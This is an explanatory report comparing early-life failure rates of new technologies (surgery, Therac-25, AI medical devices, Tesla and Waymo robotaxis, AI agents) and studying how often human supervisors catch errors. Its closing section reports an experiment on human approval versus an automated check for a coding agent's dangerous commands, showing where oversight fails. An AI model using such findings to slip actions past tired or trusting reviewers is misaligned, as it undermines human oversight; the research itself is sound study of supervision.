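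Practising surgeons needed less proctoring once hospitals taught the operation during ordinary surgical training, when every surgeon already had a supervisor. By about 2000, new surgeons had typically done more than 50 of these operations before they qualified. Better technique also lowered the injury rate. Experience alone would not have been enough, because Nezhat and colleagues report that even if the learning period lasts 200 operations, at least a third of the injuries came from errors in how surgeons in general performed the procedure. Surgeons later adopted a standard check, in which they identify the structures clearly before cutting anything.

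The learning period started again when the tools changed. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) studied US Medicare patients who had gallbladder operations between 2010 and 2019, including 15,145 whose surgeons used robotic instruments that they controlled themselves. It estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. About 87% of the surgeons did fewer than ten. The exact threshold is uncertain because so few surgeons did that many, but most patients had a surgeon who was still near the start of the learning period.

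### Nuclear reactors and passenger lifts

Reactor accidents are much rarer than surgical injuries, and researchers disagree about whether the rate has fallen. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, per 3,704 years of reactor operation. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts and estimates one per 1,900 years of operation. With about 450 reactors running, there would be a core melt every eight years at the first rate and every four at the second.

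Visualizing Energy thinks the present risk of a core melt is lower than the historical average, because most melts happened in the industry's early years and many were at experimental reactors. *Learning Curve Estimation Techniques for Nuclear Industry* estimated from nine accidents that the chance of a plant having a serious flaw fell from 10% to 1% as the industry developed. Rose and Sweeting, however, found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on which database they used. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that accidents had become less frequent but more severe. Because there have been so few accidents, the conclusion can depend on which period and which list of accidents a study uses.

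The trend is clearer for smaller events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that reactors' safety systems have had to act much less often since 1985, though the risk of a severe accident may not have fallen by the same proportion. Here, too, human supervision continues, with operators in reactor control rooms around the clock.

Passenger lifts had attendants who opened the doors, controlled the car and judged when to stop. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), a lift that needed no attendant existed by 1900, but passengers walked out when they saw nobody at the controls. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes an early lift that could run automatically but still had emergency and manual controls for an operator, which the magazine's historian interprets as designers' reluctance to remove the operator entirely.

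Elevator attendants therefore remained partly because passengers trusted them. In 1945 they went on strike in New York and brought much of the city to a halt, which gave building owners a strong reason to do without them. By 1953 a union president was defending attendants as protection against robbery and assault, according to a press report preserved by the Pessimists Archive. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that New York's transit authority still had attendants in five of its deepest stations when it announced plans to reassign them, which drew protests. Without accident rates from before and after attendants were removed, nobody can say how much safety they added in their last decades. Cost and public confidence seem to have ended their work more than a measured safety record did.

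### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Only 11 machines were in service, and they had run since 1983, apparently without incident until the first overdose.

The Therac-25's software looked mature because its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had based it on a 1972 program for an earlier machine, the Therac-6. But the earlier machines had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

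Investigators later found one of the Therac-25's software faults in the Therac-20, an older model with hardware interlocks. The fault had injured nobody there because the interlocks stopped the overdose. The Therac-20's good safety record therefore could not show whether its software was safe without the interlocks. An AI system's record under human supervision has the same weakness, because the supervisor may have been preventing harm.

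Human supervision didn't make up for the missing interlocks. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and kept doing so until the machine stopped accepting the command. AECL later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. Pressing the key was standard practice, because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported that it indicated too low a dose about 40 times on some days. Another operator had been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

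AECL could not reproduce the failure that caused the Hamilton accident, but it blamed a faulty switch, changed the machines and claimed that they were now at least 100,000 times safer in this respect. Four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software fault as it was found did not make the machine safe. The eventual changes included an independent hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

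### Is AI less reliable when new?

These histories support the claim that new technologies, and new versions of old ones, can fail much more often at first. Keyhole surgery, for example, initially led to three to five times as many bile-duct injuries as the method it replaced. A poor start is therefore not unique to AI, but these histories do not show that AI is less reliable at release than earlier technologies were.

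Ranking AI directly against earlier technologies would require a common unit. Airline accident rates count the harm that remains after pilots, backup systems and air traffic controllers have dealt with most faults, while AI error rates often count wrong outputs before anyone has corrected them. Comparing a model that gives 50,000 wrong answers in a million with a jet that has 0.04 fatal accidents in a million flights would not show which was more reliable. Some older records give only totals. Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* reports that boiler explosions killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of boilers in use.

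Comparing a new system with whatever did the same task before is fairer, as surgeons did with keyhole and open operations. Researchers can do the same for robotaxis, because data on crashes per mile also exist for human drivers. For an AI system that writes software or answers legal questions, they would first have to measure how often people make equally harmful mistakes.

Survivorship bias also makes past technologies look safer than they were. People thought jets and keyhole surgery worth improving, and both became safe over decades, while abandoned technologies have no later record to compare. People tolerate less harm now. At generation 1's rate of 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights, the 35.2 million flights of 2025 would have produced about 86 fatal accidents, which passengers and regulators would be unlikely to accept. A product's reliability at release also depends on how much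 it has been tested. If AI products have more faults at release, one reason may be that developers release them at a stage when an aircraft would still be in flight testing.

AI differs from these older technologies in ways that affect supervision. A developer can offer a new model to millions of people on the day of release, whereas an aircraft maker needs years to build a large fleet. Updates also come faster: Airbus' four generations of jet began 12, 16 and 8 years apart, while a model such as Gemini Flash can have several new versions in one year. AI's tasks are also open-ended, and experience with one may not carry over to another. A surgeon who has mastered keyhole gallbladder operations still needs 25 to 30 operations to become proficient in a keyhole treatment for acid reflux, according to Gibbs and Auerbach. People use one AI model for thousands of unrelated tasks, and MITRE warns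 that they will use it in ways its testers did not anticipate.

The strongest reason for optimism about AI is that one fix can reach every copy of a system within hours. Every surgeon had to learn the keyhole operation separately, and injury rates took more than a decade to fall back to those of open surgery. Airlines cannot replace older aircraft quickly, and in 2025, 37 years after the first generation 4 jet entered service, earlier generations still made 41% of flights.

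A shared repair helps more when engineers find the cause quickly. Suppose a fault produces one failure in every 100,000 uses. A product with 1,000 uses a day will take about 100 days to fail for the first time, and probably won't fail again in the following month. A product with 10 million uses a day will fail within about 15 minutes. About 3,000 more failures will follow if the repair takes a month, and about 100 if it takes a day. AECL could change all 11 of its machines within weeks of the Hamilton accident, but it had misidentified the cause.

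## Error rates of new and established AI systems

Makers of AI medical devices and operators of robotaxis have to report failures to US regulators, so outsiders can track the error rates of these systems better than those of most other AI systems. Regulators count recalls for devices and crashes for cars, and both counts are incomplete. Software agents have no such reporting system, and the published figures for them mostly compare one model with its successor.

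### Recalls of AI medical devices

Nearly all AI medical devices in the US reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) procedure that does not require makers to test a device prospectively on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 such devices in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. A recall can be a withdrawal or a correction, such as a software fix. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices.

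Some of that doubling may come from differences in how long researchers tracked the devices. A device cleared in 2023 cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year. If recalls occurred at a constant rate, about half would fall in the first year for devices tracked for two years, and about a tenth for devices tracked for ten. The comparison study covered 2008 to 2017, so its older devices had much more time to have late recalls. The 60 devices also averaged three recalls each, and a few with many more can raise the first-year share.

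Lee and colleagues also report the share of devices that had no recall by a given age, counting each device once and only for as long as researchers could follow it. The share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. Dividing each share by the one before it gives the proportion of unrecalled devices that remained so over the years in between. For the second and third years together, this is 93.5 / 96.6 = 0.968. The square root is 0.984, so an average of about 98.4% of these devices got through each of the two years without a first recall.

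| Time since clearance | No recall at the start | No recall at the end | Risk of a first recall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The yearly risk fell by almost three-quarters, as it would if AI devices had early-life failures. The last row is the least certain because it is based on at most 16 recalled devices, and probably fewer. It also covers only devices cleared before late 2021, which may differ from the newer devices that make up most of the first row. As with the factory's pumps, the average can fall without any one device improving.

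Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices approved up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after approval. The researchers fitted a Weibull curve, in which the risk of recall at time t is proportional to t^(α − 1). The shape parameter, α, works like the exponent b in the Duane model. The risk falls with time only if α is below 1, so the curve can test directly for a falling rate.

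The article does not give a value for α, but one can be estimated from its recall risks. For a typical radiology device supported by a clinical study, the chance of a recall was 0.31% after 30 days and 3.69% after 365 days. Both the time and the risk grew about twelvefold, so α is very close to 1. If α had been 0.5, the risk after a year would have been only about 1.1%. The recall rate in the model is therefore roughly constant over the first year, not falling.

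The two results may be compatible. The early loss of risky devices could lower the average risk across all devices, as in Lee and colleagues' data, while each device's own risk stayed level. Ren and colleagues' model accounts for this effect by adjusting for differences between devices, such as whether they include hardware and whether anyone has reported problems with them. But 43 recalls are too few to establish how the risk changes over time, and a Weibull curve cannot show a risk that rises and then falls. The recall dates hint at such a pattern, since a quarter of the recalls came in the first 263 days and another quarter in the next 195, before the pace slowed. Recalls also lag behind the failures that cause them, because hospitals have to install a device, use it and report a problem before its maker recalls it.

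The small number of recalls also makes the estimates imprecise. The one-year risk of 3.69% has a 95% credible interval, the range in which the model places the true value with 95% probability, of 1.15% to 12.67%. For the same device without a clinical study, the estimate is 4.91%, with an interval of 1.63% to 16.81%, so the two ranges largely overlap. For one group of devices with reported problems in use, the interval runs from about 10% to 98%. The model estimated the effects of more than 30 device characteristics from 43 recalls, and only 31 devices had reported problems in use. Many devices were also too new for late recalls to have appeared, and Lee and colleagues list the short follow-up of devices cleared after 2022 as a limitation of their study.

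Testing before release may matter as much as age. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' unadjusted data, 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those that had one. After adjustment, the difference shrinks to about a third, and the data are also consistent with no difference. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which compiled the sample that Ren and colleagues used, found published clinical studies for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices.

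Recalls are an imperfect measure of AI errors. Makers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of the products that were software alone, so some recalls probably had little to do with AI. However, diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted. Their data also leave out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so they may miss both faults and repairs. A recall also does not mean that the repair is finished, since 108 of the recalls were still unresolved at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit assumes that engineers repair a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and these makers were often far slower.

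Problems with how people used the devices were the most strongly linked to recalls. Makers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems of this kind, compared with 31 of the other 872. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device outside the settings it was designed for. Operating conditions can change at any point in a device's life, which may be another reason why its risk does not simply decline with age.

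### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and safety monitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). By mid-January 2026 the fleet had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, and Tesla had reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) calculates a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles.

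With only 14 crashes, chance can noticeably affect the measured crash rate. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 14 is consistent with a true average anywhere from 7.7 to 23.5. Across 800,000 miles, that is between one crash every 34,000 miles and one every 105,000.

Even the better end of that range is worse than the usual benchmarks for human drivers. Tesla's own safety report gives one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and NHTSA's figures imply one police-reported crash about every 500,000. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs (2026) lowers the NHTSA figure to one every 200,000 miles to include unreported crashes. But the robotaxi count also includes contacts that a human driver might not consider a crash. Of the five crashes from December and January, the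 only one that sounds clearly serious was a car driving into a fixed object at 17 mph. In the others, cars backed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, touched a heavy truck at 4 mph, and collided with a bus while standing still.

The benchmarks therefore overstate the gap, but the monitors may have prevented other crashes, as the Therac-20's interlocks prevented overdoses. Human intervention also caused some of the 14 crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in July 2025 in which a monitor asked for help and a remote operator then drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

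Whether the supervised fleet's crash rate held steady or rose sharply depends on which mileage estimate is right. Tesla had reported nine crashes by the end of November. Jacobs estimates that the fleet had driven about 500,000 miles by then, which implies one crash every 55,000 miles up to November and about one every 60,000 afterwards. Gioino's estimate of 700,000 miles by November implies one crash every 78,000 miles up to that point and one every 20,000 afterwards.

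Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports up to September, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles by then and crashed about once every 83,000 miles. The Poisson range, one crash every 56,000 to 130,000 miles, overlaps the range for the cars with monitors. Removing the monitors therefore did not clearly raise or lower the crash rate, though Tesla may have removed them first where driving was easiest.

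Driverless robotaxi crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the crash rate per mile appears to have halved. The driverless fleet had covered only 380,000 miles by late July, so its nine crashes up to the end of that month came in about 450,000 miles, or one every 50,000. The next 15 came in about 1.5 million miles, or one every 100,000. These figures don't support Motorhead's argument that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than mileage, though with only 24 crashes the drop in the rate could be chance, and later reports may add crashes to the most recent months.

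Companies' own summaries can give a different impression from the federal reports. In July, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead counted at least six driverless crashes in May and June alone, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla's later safety report lists 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October with no airbag deployments, no pedestrians or cyclists struck and nobody injured by a robotaxi. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made first contact. The report left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital.

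The airbag figure is more informative than the injury figure. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment over the same distance, and at that rate the chance of no such crashes is under 2%. Tesla's robotaxis may therefore have more minor contacts than human drivers but fewer severe crashes. The evidence is still weak, because Tesla calculated the benchmark itself and a single severe crash would change the figures noticeably.

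In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and it crashed eight times in two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Early-life failures are expected in a new design, but Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, and that the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) adds that Tesla has not said how many miles the Cybercab has driven, and without that figure nobody can calculate its crash rate.

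### Waymo's record over time

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has driven about a hundred times as far without a person at the wheel. Its safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

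Waymo's benchmark is more careful than most. It uses human crashes from the counties where Waymo operates, leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the districts where the cars drive most, and adds the 32% of injury crashes that police never record. Waymo also publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation. The benchmark's human average still includes drunk drivers and old cars, which is a weakness because a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The benchmark is also limited to cities that get little snow.

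Waymo has operated for several years, so its record can show whether one service improved. Its rate of all reported crashes changed most, falling from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The number of crashes in Los Angeles County still rose, from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, because the fleet was growing.

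The tenfold fall in Waymo's crash rate may overstate its gain in reliability, because minor contacts make up much of the total and their count depends on what companies report. Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles in 2026, while Waymo's rate in 2023 was nearly five times as high. The two figures probably count different things, which is a likelier explanation than Tesla having made a much better start. More severe crashes are harder to overlook and easier to compare, and Waymo's rate for these has improved much less.

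The technology newsletter Understanding AI reported 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in Waymo's first 96 million miles, up to June 2025. A year later Waymo's total was about 80, which means about 46 more crashes in the next 175 million miles. The rate fell by about a quarter, from 0.35 to 0.26 per million miles, but chance alone would produce a difference that large fairly often. Waymo may also have revised its counting rules in the meantime, since a worked example on its own page uses the same 34 crashes with only 71.1 million miles.

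Waymo's reductions relative to human drivers have hardly changed either. The table combines the newsletter's figures with those from Waymo's current page and two earlier releases, its update at 170 million miles and its June 2026 update.

| Data up to | Driverless miles (millions) | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployment | Fewer crashes with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 | 79% | 80% |
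| December 2025 | 170 | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220 | 82% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 | 82% | 82% |

Each row includes all the miles before it, which smooths out recent changes. But if Waymo had halved its injury crashes after December 2025, the last figure would be about 85%, so no improvement of that size occurred. One reason may be that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes, and engineers can do little about those drivers by repairing the car's software. Of the 186 crashes Waymo reported in Los Angeles County in 2026, 82 happened while the car was stopped. Waymo has cut injury crashes at intersections by 96%, but rear-end collisions by only 48%.

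Expanding into new cities tests whether a mature system stays reliable when its operating conditions change. If Bishop and Bloomfield's saw-tooth pattern holds, there would be more crashes at first in each new city.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
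| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Austin and Atlanta, the two newest cities, together had 0.61 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.68 in the other three. That is some evidence that experience in one city carries over to another, at least among cities with mild weather. The figures cover the whole period in each city, so a brief rise in crashes just after launch would not show up. Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.67.

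Waymo has also had faults that every car shared. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that in 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them crash into chains, gates and other barriers.

### Why the two fleets do not form one curve

Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis differ in too many ways for their crash rates to show how one technology improves with experience. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and Tesla's do not. Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the cars, and Motorhead found five crashes that happened while one was driving. No crash report from Waymo or from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving. If Tesla's crash rate fell to Waymo's level, the drop alone would not show whether experience, new sensors or fewer remote drivers had caused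 it.

Location also affects crash rates. As the table shows, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a fleet could look better or worse because of where it operates. In Austin, where both companies operate, Tesla's driverless cars had covered 2.1 million miles by October, about a tenth of Waymo's distance there by June. At Waymo's average rate, Tesla's whole driverless fleet would have had about one crash with an airbag deployment by then. It had none, but that does not show whether Tesla is better or worse than Waymo.

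Until 2026, Tesla had NHTSA withhold the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo's and Zoox's were public. Researchers could count Tesla's crashes but could not tell whether the software, the monitor, a remote operator or another driver was responsible. Tesla's early record also comes from cars with monitors aboard, whereas Waymo's published rates cover only cars without a human driver. The newsletter Understanding Robots warns that a vehicle's performance with safety drivers does not necessarily predict its performance without them. Tesla's California permits still require a driver at the wheel, so the data it collects there has the same limitation.

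Some specialists doubt even the simpler comparison with human drivers. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. His doubt is reasonable for minor crashes, because people report so few of theirs. For injury crashes in Waymo's present cities, the gap is now too large for under-reporting to explain. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the human injury rate were about a fifth of the estimate. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the L.A. Times that the best technology crashes less often than human drivers, but that the same cannot be said of the whole industry.

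### Better successors and matured systems

AI agents that do office and software work have improved faster than either robotaxis or medical devices. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid people to do, at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

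The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The failure rate, which matters more to a supervisor, fell by about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. A company that gave such projects to the newest agent would still have to reject or redo more than half of the results.

The two scores belong to different models, so they don't show that a deployed system matured. The newer model did better because it was more capable, not because engineers had repaired faults that users found in the old one. A company that installed the best agent of October 2025 and never changed it would still have an agent that completes about one project in 40 to a professional standard. The choice between models available at the same time can matter as much as a year of progress. In Anthropic's own table, its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's result.

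The earlier technologies improved in both ways. Each generation of jets was a better successor to the last, while surgeons who learned keyhole surgery got better at the same operation. Waymo's record lies in between, because the company has kept one service running while changing its software and vehicles. The distinction matters for supervision because supervisors can build on what they know about a system's errors when engineers repair it, but they may face fewer errors and know less about them when a successor replaces it.

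Suppose an agent makes errors in 8 of every 100 tasks and its supervisors have learned to catch 75% of them, so 2 get through. Its successor makes 5 errors per 100 tasks, of which 2 are familiar from the old agent and 3 are new. If the supervisors still catch 75% of the familiar errors but only 40% of the new ones, an average of 0.5 familiar errors and 1.8 new ones get through, or 2.3 in total. The new agent makes over a third fewer errors, but slightly more go uncaught until the supervisors learn to recognise the new ones.

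To find out whether an agent becomes more reliable with use, a company would have to keep the same model for months and track its failure rate on a random sample of its work. Benchmark scores cannot replace this record, because a benchmark tests each model on the same projects, without customers who report faults or engineers who fix them.

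## How often human supervisors notice errors

The last example assumed that supervisors catch 75% of an agent's familiar errors and 40% of its new ones. Catch rates in experiments and real work range more widely, from about 5% to over 90%. Psychologists identified three reasons for low rates long before anyone supervised an AI agent: people's attention fades during a long watch, they stop checking a machine that is usually right, and they overlook things that rarely appear.

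### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). He built a test as monotonous as the job, in which participants watched a pointer move around a blank white surface, one step a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times every 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). Some participants watched for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

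Participants missed far more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Participants who took the break recovered fully. Others were told to expect a telephone call during the watch, and they improved sharply when it came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. Warning participants that they would need to be especially alert at a certain point made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, concludes that interruptions and feedback on performance can reduce the decline, but that urging people to concentrate does not.

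Psychologists still disagree about the cause. A tired watcher may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, may want stronger evidence before reporting one, or may simply stop looking. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such judgements, separates the ability to tell them apart from the willingness to report:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound decisions wrongly questioned)

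The measure d′ shows how well a reviewer can tell errors from sound decisions. It is z(share of errors caught) minus z(share of sound decisions wrongly questioned), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly questions 5% of sound decisions has a d′ of 2.5. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object, these shares might fall to 60% and 1.3%. The d′ would still be 2.5, but twice as many errors would get through. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions in which this ability usually declined, but later researchers have challenged that finding.

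The largest study of real work found no vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts who examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. About 1% of the women had cancer, so cancers were about as rare as Mackworth's skips. The experts' detection rate did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They also became faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case.

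The experts worked at their own pace, took breaks when they chose, and knew that a missed cancer could be fatal, none of which was true of Mackworth's participants. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a study in which baggage screeners who stopped after 20 minutes spotted no more simulated threats than those who could continue for an hour. The mammogram experts seemed to become more reluctant to recall women, but because they recalled so many at first, this mostly spared healthy women unnecessary tests. A supervisor who rejects only a few of an AI system's proposals has less room to become more reluctant to reject them without missing errors.

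Supervisors of AI systems often cannot set their own pace. A safety driver, for example, has to keep watching while the car is moving. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone.

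### Trust in a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's participants worked without help, but people who supervise an automated system may check less because they know the system is checking too. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues tested this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched the gauges for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, they did well in both conditions.

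In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called this kind of under-checking "complacency" and concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Users of AI agents are in a similar position to the participants in the simulation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

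Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, so explanations may help or harm depending on the task.

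High agreement with a system doesn't prove automation bias. The EDPS notes that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That would be reasonable if VioGén were right 95% of the time and the police disagreed only when it was wrong. But the police could also have reached 95% by rejecting a random 5% of recommendations. To tell the difference, an auditor needs to know how often the police disagreed when VioGén was wrong.

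Supervisors may also notice an error and let it pass. Staff at Polish job centres could change an algorithm's classification of a job seeker, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In a log, an error that someone noticed but felt unable to correct looks the same as one that nobody noticed.

### Errors that rarely appear

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to find targets, such as tools, in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage, and varied how often a target appeared. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that volunteers missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of the images as when they appeared in 50%. One explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner.

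The effect is even clearer for individual types of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 types of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI agent may similarly make dozens of kinds of error, each much rarer than its errors overall.

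Professionals miss rare targets too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the share of cancers that radiologists missed during this normal work at up to 30%. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 mammograms together, so half of what they saw showed cancer, and they missed a much smaller share.

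These studies tested image search, which is a different skill from judging a prescription or a line of code. But if the effect carries over, supervisors will catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves, because the errors will be rarer.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, originally asked users to approve each action by default. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests with "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks actions it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with human approval.

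A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and in each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about their response to this request.

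Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, so readers can calculate how often both stopped the command and how often neither did.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
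| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated check allowed 116 of the commands it should have caught. Adding the human reviewers would have stopped six of them, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The reviewers would have caught about 17 if they had been as good at spotting these commands as they were at spotting the rest, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

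The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The check's catch rate did not change. Fading attention, growing trust and the rarity of dangerous commands could each explain the testers' decline, and the experiment cannot separate them.

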